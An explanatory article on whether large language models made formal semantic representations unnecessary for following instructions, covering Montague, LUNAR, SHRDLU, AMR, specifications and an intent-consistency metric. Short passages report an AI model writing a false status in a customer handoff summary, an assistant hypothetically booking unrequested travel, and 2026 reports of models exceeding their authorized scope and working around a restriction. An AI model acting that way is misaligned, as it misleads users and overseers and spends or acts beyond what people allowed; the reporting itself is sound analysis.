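# Whether language models made formalizing natural language unnecessary for following instructions

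## How computers came to take instructions in ordinary language

Natural-language instruction following is the task of getting a computer to do what a person asks in a human language, such as English, rather than in a program. For most of the history of computing, researchers working on this task assumed that a sentence had to be translated into a formal language before a machine could act on it. A formal language is a notation whose grammar and meaning follow explicit rules, such as a logic, a database query language or a programming language. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now carry out ordinary requests although nobody has written translation rules for them. People disagree about whether this makes the translation step unnecessary.

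Formalizing natural language was first meant to spare users from having to learn special computer languages. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, observed that even specialists often know what they want the machine to do and can say it in English, but still have to search a manual for the right "incantation". Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, called computers "tyrants" for requiring special languages. Both men wrote programs that accepted typed English and translated it into a formal representation before acting on it. A logician gave the clearest account of how such a translation could work.

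### English as a formal language

Richard Montague (1930–1971) taught philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles, and for most of his career he thought the logic of ordinary English was a bad subject to study. In a 1964 textbook, he and a colleague called its systematic study "either extremely laborious or impossible". *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* (Caponigro, 2026) traces his change of mind to a seminar he taught in Amsterdam in early 1966. Montague opened his first paper on the subject, *English as a Formal Language*, by denying that "an important theoretical difference exists between formal and natural languages".

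The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) explains that Montague thought a single, mathematically precise theory could cover the grammar and meaning of both natural and formal languages. He did not mean that somebody designed English the way people design programming languages, which would be plainly false.

Such a theory relies on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes the principle as a presupposition of most contemporary work on meaning. Defenders of the principle point out that people understand sentences they have never encountered, which would be odd if they had to learn the meaning of each sentence separately.

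Take "John walks and sings". Let the meaning of "walks" be the set of all individuals who walk, and the meaning of "sings" the set of all who sing. One rule of grammar joins the two verbs with "and", and a matching rule of meaning takes the intersection of the two sets, which leaves the individuals who do both. Another rule of grammar puts a name in front of the verb phrase, and its partner makes the sentence true exactly when the individual with that name belongs to the set. In logical notation the result is

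Walks(John) ∧ Sings(John)

where ∧ stands for "and". Anyone in the intersection is also in the set of walkers, so "John walks" follows. A machine can draw that inference from the form of the expression, with no idea who John is.

Longer sentences show what the notation buys. "Every man loves a woman" may mean that each man loves some woman or other, or that one particular woman has the love of them all. No word in it is ambiguous. Montague's solution was to let the grammar build the sentence in two different ways, each with its own meaning:

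∀x (Man(x) → ∃y (Woman(y) ∧ Loves(x, y)))

∃y (Woman(y) ∧ ∀x (Man(x) → Loves(x, y)))

(∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y such that", and → means "if … then".) The difference is visible in the formulas but not in the English, though the formulas don't show which of the two the speaker meant.

Montague wanted to characterize truth and entailment (what follows from what), not to build a machine that obeys orders. He worked out full rules only for fragments of English, and offered some suggestions about commands in a footnote. His theory specifies what would have to be the case for "John walks" to be true, but not whether John is in fact walking. To fetch an answer or move an object, a computer also needs a connection between the symbols and actual data or things, which the theory doesn't supply.

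### LUNAR

In his 1967 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Woods started from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's notion of truth conditions, the conditions under which a sentence is true, and wrote those conditions as procedures that a machine could run. He called the approach procedural semantics. In this approach, the meaning of "contains" is the procedure that checks whether one thing contains another.

His best-known system, LUNAR, grew out of a NASA project. Geologists were to type questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks and get answers from a table of 13,000 entries, without having to know that the database filed high-alkali rocks under the code TYPEAS. A parser with a large hand-written grammar first worked out the structure of the sentence. A set of hand-written rules then turned that structure into a formal expression, and a third component ran the expression against the database.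 A request to print every sample that contains silicon comes out as follows:

```
(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) :
    (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))
```

Read from left to right, the expression tells the machine to go through the samples one at a time, keep those that contain silicon, and print their names. It is both a small program and a meaning representation, a formal expression meant to capture what a sentence means.

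At a demonstration of a preliminary version in 1971, LUNAR understood and correctly answered 78% of the questions. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips such as dictionary errors, and 10% because of real problems with grammar or meaning. The 78% figure is impressive because the people asking had not been told how to phrase their questions. But the organizers admitted only questions that the database could answer, and they excluded comparatives, which the program could not yet handle. Woods concedes that LUNAR was never fully tested in real operational use. Vice's *How NASA’s Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* quotes the final report, in which the team rules out questions that call for judgment, such as whether the moon has a hot core.

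In the expression above, CONTAIN, SAMPLES and PRINTOUT do something only because a programmer wrote a subroutine for each. This is why LUNAR was limited to moon rocks. Its dictionary of about 3,500 words was large for its day but useless for a task such as booking a flight. Woods applied the same general method to airline timetables before LUNAR and to travel budgets after it, but every new subject needed its own predicates, classes and commands, with a procedure behind each one.

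### SHRDLU

Unlike LUNAR, which mostly answered questions, SHRDLU carried out orders. Terry Winograd developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970. It controlled a simulated robot hand and a table of toy blocks, pyramids and a box, shown on a display screen. In the sample dialogue in Winograd's thesis, the user types "pick up a big red block". A green block is sitting on the red one, so the program moves the green block to a free space and then lifts the red one. When told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it replies that it does not understand which pyramid the user means.

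SHRDLU analyzed grammar and meaning together, consulting its stored facts about the blocks as it went, rather than finishing the grammatical analysis first. One order from the dialogue, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", has two grammatical readings. Either the blue pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. Writing a formula for each reading would not settle which one was meant, but SHRDLU could check the scene. No blue pyramid stood on a block at that point in the dialogue, so the first reading made no sense, and the program carried out the second.

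The program could even learn new words. At first it could not interpret "steeple", which was not in its dictionary. The user then defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid and typed "build one", and the program did.

The program did all this with a vocabulary of 200 words. Winograd said openly that he would give it detailed knowledge of one subject and let people talk about that, rather than attempt arbitrary sentences about unknown subjects. He wanted the grammar to be broad enough that a stranger could type any reasonable sentence within the vocabulary and have it understood. But the sample dialogue is a demonstration, and it doesn't show how often a stranger's request would have failed.

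An example from his preface shows how large the difficulty is. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", and "they" means the councilmen. If the ending is "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. A reader must know something about councilmen to tell who is meant. In the blocks world, the program began with the size, shape, color and position of every object, and a few programs covered everything that could happen to those objects. Nobody had a comparable inventory for municipal politics, or for most of what people ask each other to do.

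### Restricting the writer

If no grammar can cover all of English, another option is to have people write in a restricted form of it. A controlled language is a subset of a natural language with strict rules about vocabulary, grammar and interpretation. Some are meant only to make manuals easier for people to read, while others let a program translate every permitted sentence into logic in exactly one way.

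Attempto Controlled English, which Norbert Fuchs and colleagues at the University of Zurich began to develop in the 1990s, is one of the controlled languages that a program can translate. It reads like slightly stiff English, and fixed rules resolve its ambiguities. Word order determines the order of the quantifiers, so "Every man loves a woman" means that each man loves some woman, not necessarily the same one. To say that they all love the same woman, a writer must use "There is a woman that every man loves". In "A customer inserts a card with a code", the phrase "with a code" modifies "inserts", even if the writer meant it to describe the card. To describe the card, the writer uses "a card that carries a code".

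Users of such a language can add their own nouns and verbs, so they are not limited to writing about rocks or blocks. But they have to learn and remember the rules of interpretation, and a sentence can look natural and still translate into something its author did not intend. The resulting logic, like Montague's, does not carry out instructions by itself, so someone must still connect "inserts" to a machine with a slot.

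### Language models

Researchers later replaced many of the hand-written rules with parsers that learned from sentences paired with formal expressions, but these parsers still translated each sentence into a formal expression. A large language model is instead trained first to continue text.

A program first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has a number. The model is a large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a low one.

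The function's behavior depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. During training, a computer sets their values by running the model over an enormous quantity of text, comparing its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusting the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This procedure doesn't use a grammar book or a dictionary of meanings.

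To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, give the standard formula. If x is the input text and o the output, made up of tokens o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, then

p(o | x) = p(o₁ | x) × p(o₂ | x, o₁) × p(o₃ | x, o₁, o₂) × …

The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the input and the output tokens before it. The input text, called the prompt, includes the user's request, which the model processes like any other text on which the next token depends.

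A model with this training alone is an unreliable assistant. Given the line "Write a short apology to my neighbor", it may produce an apology, or it may produce four more writing exercises, because such lines appear in lists of exercises on many web pages. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests carried out well and on ratings of how well responses carry out requests.

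In the version OpenAI published in 2022 with its InstructGPT models, people first wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and the model trained on these in the usual way, token by token. Then the model produced several responses to the same prompt, and raters ranked them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the developers adjusted the first model so that its responses scored higher with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. Raters preferred the responses of a small tuned model to those of an untuned one a hundred times its size. Developers have since replaced part of the human rating with automatic checks and with ratings by other models. Raters judge responses without having to write down, in logic or any other form, what a request means.

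LUNAR had to translate an English question into a formal query before its database component could run anything. A language model gets from the prompt to the first token of its response by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and no designer decided what each number should stand for. The calculation never requires a formula of the kind that Woods or Montague would have written. Given the order about the blue pyramid, a model can respond in a way that fits one reading or the other without writing out either.

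A language model can produce formal expressions if someone trains it or asks it to. Zhang and colleagues trained several models further to turn sentences such as "Mary didn't commit a crime" into logical structures, and most of these models matched the correct structures more closely than the older parsers in the comparison did. But the models generated the structures as text, one token at a time, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the structures follow the grammar of the notation. On 1,195 test sentences, even the most reliable of these models produced 18 ill-formed structures, while a parser in the same comparison that assembles its output from parts by rule produced none.

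Some people conclude from the success of these models that machines learn to follow a person's intent better from examples and ratings than from any specification their designers could write. Others answer that the models are opaque and respond inconsistently when the same request is reworded, and that these problems are a renewed reason to put a formal step between the request and the action.

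## Four things that are called formalizing language

People who say that language models have made formalization unnecessary and people who deny it are often talking about different things. "Formalizing language" can mean working out a complete theory of what sentences mean, writing down the meaning of a sentence inside a system, translating a request into a language that a program can execute, or stating exactly what a correct result must satisfy. A language model could make one of these pointless without touching the others. Take a traveler in London who types:

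"Book the cheapest flight to Oslo that arrives before noon."

### A theory of meaning

A complete theory of meaning, of the kind Montague hoped for, is a finite set of explicit rules that gives the truth conditions of every sentence in a language. An order is neither true nor false, so for an order the rules would give the conditions under which somebody has carried it out. Let M(x) be short for

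Flight(x) ∧ To(x, Oslo) ∧ arrival(x) < 12:00

Then somebody has carried out the traveler's order if

∃x (M(x) ∧ Booked(x) ∧ ∀y (M(y) → price(x) ≤ price(y)))

In words, there is a booked flight to Oslo that arrives before 12:00, and no other flight to Oslo that arrives before 12:00 costs less.

The English is ambiguous, and the formula resolves this by comparing prices only among flights that arrive before noon. The English could also mean the cheapest flight of the whole day, but only if it arrives before noon, though few travelers would intend that. On that reading, if the cheapest flight lands at three in the afternoon, there is nothing to book.

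The formula leaves other points open. "Oslo" is only a symbol in it, and nothing specifies whether it means the main airport at Gardermoen or Torp, about 110 kilometers south of the city, which budget airlines have sold as Oslo. The 12:00 has no time zone, and a flight that lands at 12:30 Oslo time lands at 11:30 London time. The traveler's budget is also missing, and no rule of English could supply it, because the traveler never mentioned one.

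A theory of English, unlike a formula for one sentence, would be a set of rules that derives the right formula for every sentence. Montague (1970), in *Universal grammar*, wrote that nobody had yet constructed an adequate and comprehensive theory, and LUNAR and SHRDLU worked without one. A complete theory was therefore already unnecessary for following instructions in 1971. Linguists also want a theory to explain why one sentence follows from another. A machine that books flights correctly doesn't explain this, so it doesn't make the theory unnecessary for that purpose.

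According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Montague translated English into logical formulas for convenience and could in principle have assigned sets and functions to the English expressions directly.

### A meaning representation

A meaning representation, such as LUNAR's expression about silicon, only has to capture what a sentence means, regardless of how a system uses it. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a widely used notation, represents a sentence as what *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* calls a rooted, directed, acyclic graph.

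 In such a graph, as the 2025 survey explains, the nodes stand for concepts and the arrows between them for relations. Slightly simplified, and in AMR's text format, the request looks like this:

```
(b / book-01 :mode imperative
   :ARG0 (y / you)
   :ARG1 (f / flight
      :ARG1-of (h / have-degree-91
         :ARG2 (c / cheap)
         :ARG3 (m / most)
         :ARG5 (s / flight
            :destination (o / city :name "Oslo")
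            :ARG1-of (a / arrive-01
               :time (e / before :op1 (n / noon)))))))
```

Each slash introduces a concept and each colon a relation. The top line is an order to book, "you" is the one who books, and the flight is the thing to book. The entry have-degree-91, with "most" as its degree, marks that flight as the cheapest of the flights to Oslo that arrive before noon. The Linguistic Data Consortium lists this entry among the additions that improved AMR's handling of superlatives.

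The AMR graph stays closer to the words than the formula does. It keeps "noon" as a word with no number attached, and it doesn't connect "cheap" to a price. AMR also lacks the treatment of quantification in Zhang and colleagues' notation, so the two readings of "Every man loves a woman" would share one graph.

In exchange, AMR can represent sentences about almost anything. Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, acknowledges this broad coverage but points out that much work remains after a sentence is converted to AMR. For example, a system still has to work out that "population of X" and "number of people living in X" refer to the same figure.

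A meaning representation would be unnecessary for a task if systems without one did the task as well as systems with one, including when people reworded their requests. Experiments can test this, and the results may differ from task to task. The long lists of numbers inside a language model wouldn't count as a meaning representation even if they carried the same information, because no explicit rules fix their grammar and meaning.

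### A target language

A target language is the formal language into which a system translates a request so that a program can execute it or reason over it. The expression need not capture everything the sentence means. Liang's example is "I'm in Boston and would like to go to Portland", which becomes

flight ⊓ from.Boston ⊓ to.Portland

This picks out every flight that leaves Boston and goes to Portland. Liang writes that it is "certainly not the full linguistic meaning" of the sentence but is enough for the task.

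For the traveler in London, a system might start with this search call:

```
search_direct_flight(origin="LHR", destination="OSL",
                     date="2026-10-20")
```

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how language models serve the customers of a simulated airline, and gives the models a function with this name and these three fields.

The call includes details that the sentence lacks and omits others that the sentence gives. The traveler gave no date or departure airport, so the model has to ask for them, look them up or guess. "OSL" is the code for Gardermoen, so using it selects an airport, perhaps before anyone has noticed that there was a choice. The call has no field for "cheapest" or "before noon", so the model has to choose from the list of flights that the function returns. The booking call that comes next has eleven fields in the simulated airline, including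 cabin, baggage, insurance and payment, but none for a budget.

The same airline's database keeps all times in US Eastern time, even for arrivals in Seattle, so it matters which time zone the traveler means by "noon". One flight from New York has a listed arrival time of 12:00, which is 9:00 a.m. in Seattle. A model that compared that entry with noon would reject the flight, even though it lands three hours before noon in Seattle.

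A target language would become unnecessary for booking flights only if every program involved, including the airline's reservation system, accepted plain English. It is already unnecessary for writing an apology to a neighbor, because the only output needed is the text itself.

### A specification

A specification is a statement of what must hold of a result or a behavior, and a formal specification is one that a machine can check. Programmers' tests and contracts are examples. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes the specification, which describes what a program should do, from verification, which checks that the program does it. A specification for the Oslo booking could be a short test that runs after the model has finished, with `offers` as the list of flights on sale at the time:

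```
eligible = [f for f in offers
            if f.origin == "LHR" and f.destination == "OSL"
            and f.date == "2026-10-20"
            and f.arrival_oslo_time < "12:00"]
assert booking.flight in eligible
assert booking.flight.price == min(f.price for f in eligible)
```

The test works the same way whether the model wrote a meaning graph first, made the search call directly or clicked through a website. Whoever wrote the test had to choose which airport and which clock to use. The test has no budget limit, so a £900 ticket passes if no other eligible flight is cheaper.

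Somebody has to make these choices, and the person making the request often hasn't. In the early 1990s, American research groups comparing systems that answered questions about flights could not score a request for "late evening" flights until they had agreed which hours counted as late evening. Pieraccini and Levin report in *A Learning Approach to Natural Language Understanding* that a special committee drew up "principles of interpretation" to cover most such cases.

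Yao and colleagues check a booking by comparing the airline's database at the end of the conversation with a correct final state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits this method with "unambiguous success criteria". The criteria are unambiguous because Yao and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each simulated customer, ran a model on them, and revised them until they were sure that only one outcome fit. Real customers don't come with such instructions. In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the airline tasks from a later version of the test, the customer opens with something like "I need to cancel a booking", without account details or conditions for success. Even a perfect match in the database may not be enough, because, as Yao and colleagues note, a model can reach the right final state without getting the confirmation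 that the company's policy requires.

A formal specification would be unnecessary if nobody needed to check the results, or if people could check them just as well by looking. The traveler can read the arrival time on the ticket, but the ticket doesn't show whether a cheaper flight was on sale.

### Written or learned, formal or direct

The dispute also merges two questions about how a system gets from a request to a response. People may write the rules of the mapping by hand, or a training procedure may fit a model to examples. Separately, the mapping may produce a formal expression, or it may produce the answer or action directly. All four combinations exist:

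| | Produces a formal expression | Produces the response directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written rules** | LUNAR | ELIZA |
| **Learned mapping** | Text-to-SQL models; the function-calling models that Yao and colleagues tested | InstructGPT writing an apology |

ELIZA was a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. One of its rules turned a sentence of the form "I am …" into the reply "How long have you been …?" without translating the sentence into a formula. The program could not carry out tasks such as booking a flight.

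Text-to-SQL means translating a question into SQL, the standard query language for databases. In function calling, a model outputs the name of a program function and its arguments. Models learn to do both, and the output in both cases is a formal expression. Their success is therefore good evidence that people no longer have to write the translation rules, but it is no evidence that a system can do without a formal language.

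Pieraccini and Levin built an early system of this mixed kind at AT&T Bell Laboratories. It learned from examples to label the phrases of a request with concepts such as origin and destination. Mostly hand-written components then filled in the values, kept track of the conversation and produced an SQL query. On 687 typed requests, the system answered 68% correctly, gave 121 wrong answers and rejected the rest. The learned component caused 30 of the wrong answers and the other components caused 91.

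The components did different jobs, so this isn't a fair comparison of learning and rules. The result was still encouraging for learning, in a system that turned every request it answered into SQL. About 26 of the wrong answers arose because the system's notation for concepts was too limited to express what the user had asked, which gives some support to people who distrust formal representations.

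Pieraccini and Levin knew of systems that learned to go directly from sentence to action, but believed that a task with a very large set of possible actions needed a symbolic representation in between. In 2016, Liang was less sure that it did. He wrote that neural networks that did not separate translation from execution were simpler but "more data hungry", and that it was unclear whether they could learn complex logical reasoning that carried over to new cases.

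### Borderline cases

An expression is formal if explicit rules, independent of the model that wrote it, fix what its parts mean, regardless of how technical it looks.

Suppose a model writes a numbered plan before it books anything: "1. Find flights to Oslo. 2. Drop those that arrive after noon. 3. Book the cheapest." The plan is an intermediate step that the traveler can read, which may be useful, but it is not formal, because a person or another model has to interpret each line. Step 2 is also slightly wrong, because it keeps a flight that arrives at exactly noon when the traveler asked for one that arrives before noon. Lahiri makes the same point about tools that organize programming around requirements in ordinary language, which he calls "informal and uncheckable".

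A formal language can still use English words. Annotators rephrased each of the flight questions of the early 1990s in a restricted language, producing sentences such as "List cheapest one direction flights from Washington and to Atlanta". A parser turned every such sentence into exactly one SQL query, although these sentences look even more like clumsy English than the numbered plan does.

Pseudocode, which imitates a program without following the rules of any programming language, is partly formal at best. In "for each flight to Oslo, if it arrives before noon and costs less than the best so far, keep it", any programmer will understand the loop and the comparison in the same way. But "arrives before noon" has no exact meaning until somebody writes the code for it. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) contains lines of this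 type, such as an instruction to assert that certain numbered variables "are within a valid range if taking a flight". Such a line becomes formal when a model turns it into executable code.

The last case is a JSON object, a standard format for structured data, whose only field is free text:

```
{"request": "Book the cheapest flight to Oslo that arrives before noon."}
```

A program can check that the braces and quotation marks are in place and that the field contains text, but the request is still as informal as before.

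Yao and colleagues' test includes a real function like this, which transfers a customer to a human agent and has one field, called "summary". The choice of function is formal, because software acts on it, but the summary is ordinary English. In one recorded conversation, a model exchanged a customer's keyboard, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The model then tried to exchange a thermostat from the same order, but the software rejected the request because the order no longer counted as delivered. The model transferred the customer and wrote in the summary that the status was "indeed 'delivered'". The summary was wrong, but the call was well formed and the software accepted it.

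## What it is to follow an intent

Whether a system follows a person's intent depends on what counts as the intent, and people can disagree about that even when the request is simple. Suppose the traveler in London types "Can you find me a flight to Oslo that arrives before noon?" Taken literally, this is a question about what the system can do, and "yes" is a complete answer. The traveler meant it as a request for a flight. The traveler also has a reason for going to Oslo, say a meeting in the city center at one o'clock.

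### Words, meanings and goals

The literal content of a sentence comes from its words and grammar, whoever is speaking, and Montague's rules dealt with this kind of content. The British philosopher Paul Grice argued that what a speaker means depends on the speaker's intentions. In his 1957 article *Meaning*, he proposed, roughly, that speakers mean something by an utterance if they intend it to affect a listener, and intend this to happen partly because the listener recognizes that intention. The reader answers the traveler's question with a flight rather than a "yes" because the reader recognizes what the traveler intends.

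On Grice's account, the one o'clock meeting is not part of what the traveler meant. The traveler wants to be there on time, but didn't type the question to make anyone recognize that wish. So a flight that lands at the distant Torp airport at 11:50 may fit both the words and what the traveler meant by them, and still make the traveler miss the meeting.

People often use "intent" to mean the goal behind a request as well as its meaning. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) imagine a hurried passenger who asks "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?" The same passenger might ask "How do I get to the gate for flight 718?", and Kunievsky and Evans count both questions as expressing one intent, to find the fastest way there. The second question doesn't mention speed, so a listener has to know something about airports and people who are late to infer that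 the passenger wants the fastest way.

The wider goal matters most when something happens that the request did not cover. Kunievsky and Evans compare this to employment, where an employer can't list every situation in advance and relies on the employee to work out what the employer would want. If the airline cancels every morning flight to Oslo, an assistant that knows about the meeting can suggest flying the evening before, which it could not work out from the original sentence alone. But if it acts on its guess and books the evening flight and a hotel without asking, it spends the traveler's money on something the traveler never requested.

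### Grasping an intent and complying with it

Identifying what someone wants is different from doing it. A waiter may understand that a customer ordered soup and still bring a salad because the kitchen has too much lettuce. Conversely, a website with a single button that books the cheapest morning flight to Oslo can give a traveler the right ticket without identifying what the traveler wants.

The two kinds of failure can look the same from the outside, but they need different remedies. If an assistant books an afternoon flight, the user can't tell from the ticket whether it misread "before noon" or disregarded it. A more exact version of the request might prevent a misreading, but it won't help if the system already understands the request correctly and does something else.

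Successes are hard to interpret too. Kunievsky and Evans point out that a model may give a sensible answer only because the wording resembles something in its training text. So they study how a model's answers change when the request changes, rather than whether any one answer is good.

### Comprehension as consistency

In their definition, a language model understands intent if it responds in the same way to prompts that express the same intent, and differently to prompts that express different intents. "In the same way" refers to probabilities, because a model can give different responses to the same prompt on different occasions. Write τ(p) for the intent behind a prompt p, and π(· | p) for the response distribution, which gives the probability of every possible response to p. Then for any two prompts p and q,

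if τ(p) = τ(q), then π(· | p) = π(· | q) (consistency)

if τ(p) ≠ τ(q), then π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q) (sensitivity)

This is too strict for practical use. If one phrasing of "How much is 1+2?" makes a model slightly more likely to write "three" instead of "3", the model fails, although nobody would think it had misunderstood. Kunievsky and Evans offer a relaxed version with an evaluator, who decides which prompts share an intent and assigns a value to each response. Only the distributions of these values have to match. For the Oslo request, the value could be the flight the model books, so a chatty confirmation and a curt one would count as the same response. A further version lets the distributions for one intent differ by up to a small distance ε and requires those for different intents to differ by more.

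Whether a model counts as consistent then depends heavily on what the evaluator includes in the value. If the value includes only the flight, a model that books the right flight but insults the traveler whenever the request contains a spelling mistake still counts as consistent.

### Dividing up the variation

Kunievsky and Evans measure how close a model comes to this standard by splitting the variance of its responses (their average squared distance from the mean) into three shares. One share comes from differences in intent and another from differences in phrasing, which they call articulation. The third, the residual, is the variation that remains when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

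In an example with invented numbers, a user asks how many minutes it takes to walk 1 kilometer and how many it takes to walk 2.5 kilometers, phrasing each question in two ways. A model answers each of the four prompts many times.

| Intent | Phrasing | Mean answer (minutes) | Variance of answers to this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | "How long is a walk of 1 km?" | 10 | 4 |
| 1 km | "I have 1 km to walk. How long will I need?" | 14 | 4 |
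| 2.5 km | "How long is a walk of 2.5 km?" | 30 | 4 |
| 2.5 km | "I have 2.5 km to walk. How long will I need?" | 34 | 4 |

The mean is 12 minutes for the short walk, 32 for the long one and 22 overall. Each intent's mean is 10 minutes away from 22, so the variance between intents is 10² = 100. Within each intent, each phrasing's mean is 2 minutes away from the intent's mean, which gives 2² = 4. The variance within each prompt is also 4. The total is 108, and the shares are

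intent: 100 / 108 ≈ 92.6%

articulation: 4 / 108 ≈ 3.7%

residual: 4 / 108 ≈ 3.7%

Ideally the articulation share would be zero. The residual share should depend on the question, and be close to zero for "What is 1+1?" and large for "Tell me a random joke".

Leaving out the residual and measuring how much of the remaining variation comes from intent is not enough, because a model that hardly reacts to intent can score as high as one that reacts strongly. In the example, this ratio is 100 / 104, or about 96%. Suppose a second model hardly reacts to distance, with means of 20.8, 21.2, 22.8 and 23.2 minutes and the same variance of 4 within each prompt. Its variance is 1 between intents and 0.04 between phrasings, so the ratio is again about 96%. Yet intent accounts for only about 20% of its total variance, and nearly all the rest is noise. Kunievsky and Evans combine the ratio with the intent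 share of total variance in a single index, the harmonic mean of the two. The model in the example scores 0.94 and the second model 0.33.

Variance doesn't work for bookings, because flights can't be averaged. For responses that fall into categories, Kunievsky and Evans instead use entropy, which measures how hard the response is to predict. Suppose travelers ask equally often for the cheapest flight and the earliest, and phrase each request in two equally common ways. A model always books the right flight for three of these four prompts, but for one phrasing of "earliest" it always books the cheapest. The entropy of its bookings is about 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 comes from intent and 0.50 from phrasing. Phrasing therefore accounts for 62% of the variation in its bookings, even though the model books the right flight three times out of four.

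### Five models

Kunievsky and Evans applied the variance method to Meta's LLaMA models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. They used questions that required rough numerical estimates in transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote question templates and filled the blanks with realistic values, producing twelve intents per template that differed only in those values.

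They paraphrased each question by translating it through a chain of very different languages and back into English, which changes the wording but is supposed to preserve the meaning. GPT-4.1 filtered out versions that had changed the intent, and human reviewers found that the remaining ones largely preserved it. Each model answered every version 25 times, for a total of nearly 1.8 million usable answers.

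Intent accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and around 50% in the other three. This means that a change in what the user wanted moved the larger models' answers much more. It doesn't mean that those models understood half of the questions, since rough estimates vary even when a model has read the question correctly.

The gain with size was uneven. On the combined index, the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters came close to the LLaMA model with 70 billion. The largest LLaMA had the highest intent share in health and transportation, and the largest Gemma had the highest in the other three domains. The larger models also reacted more to wording, which Kunievsky and Evans interpret as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models picked up accidental patterns in their training text. Part of this difference probably arises because a model that hardly reacts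 to anything, like the second one in the walking example, also hardly reacts to wording.

Sensitivity to wording can also be unfair. If a model's answers change with dialect or with mistakes made by second-language writers, people who want the same thing will get systematically different results.

These results support a modest version of the claim that intent is better learned than specified. The larger models responded mainly to the words that changed the intent, though nobody had written rules for which words in a question matter. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Kunievsky and Evans leave newer reasoning models and tool use to future work. The experiment also covers only numerical estimates. Some paraphrases may have shifted the meaning slightly, so part of the articulation share may belong to intent.

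### Passing the test without understanding

A model can misread every request and still score well on this measure, as long as it misreads them all in the same way. If the model in the walking example took "km" to mean miles, all its answers would be about 1.6 times as large. The variances between intents, between phrasings and within prompts would all grow by the same factor, so their shares would stay at 92.6%, 3.7% and 3.7%.

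Kunievsky and Evans accept that their measure tests consistency, not correctness, and they recommend using it alongside tests of accuracy. They defend the choice with the example of a model trained only on 2020 economic data, which gives the same outdated answer however someone asks about 2023. That model understands the question but lacks the facts, whereas a model that consistently confuses kilometers with miles misunderstands the question. The measure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

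Kunievsky and Evans define intent as what the user wants the model to output, so their definition also treats some unrelated questions as having the same intent. Their examples include asking whether a fair coin will land heads and asking whether a number drawn from between −1 and 1 is positive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both questions should produce half ones and half zeros, so they count as one intent.

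This odd result comes from a notion of intent that avoids a different problem. If the cheapest morning flight to Oslo is also the fastest, a perfect assistant books the same flight whether someone asks for the cheapest or the fastest. Under a more ordinary notion of intent, it would fail the sensitivity condition for booking the right flight both times. But the people in the coin example want to know different things, and on Grice's account mean different things, even though a program that ignored their questions and printed 0 or 1 at random would respond perfectly to each.

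Kunievsky and Evans also write that prompts share an intent if they reliably make the model produce the same output distribution. Taken literally, that would make every model consistent by definition. Their experiment avoids this problem because the template and its values fixed each prompt's intent before any of the five models answered.

The measure doesn't distinguish understanding an intent from complying with it either. A model that answers every request with "I can't help with that" fails the sensitivity condition, even if it has identified each intent correctly. A model that always does the opposite of what people ask could pass. It arguably understands what people want, since it would otherwise have trouble doing the opposite so reliably, but it doesn't follow their intent.

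### Models that exceeded their instructions

Two reports from 2026 suggest that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work alone for long periods acted against its instructions during limited internal use. OpenAI then paused access to the model and later restored it with new safeguards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

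These models may not all have understood their limits and ignored them. In one case in OpenAI's report, the model apparently did, since it wrote openly that it was working around a restriction. In another, the model had two contradictory sets of instructions and followed the wrong one. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. Losing track of an instruction is neither knowing disobedience nor exactly a misreading.

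How much a model may do without asking is partly a judgment about what users want. In an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. A travel assistant may buy the wrong ticket if it never asks for permission, but it is nearly useless if it asks before every search.

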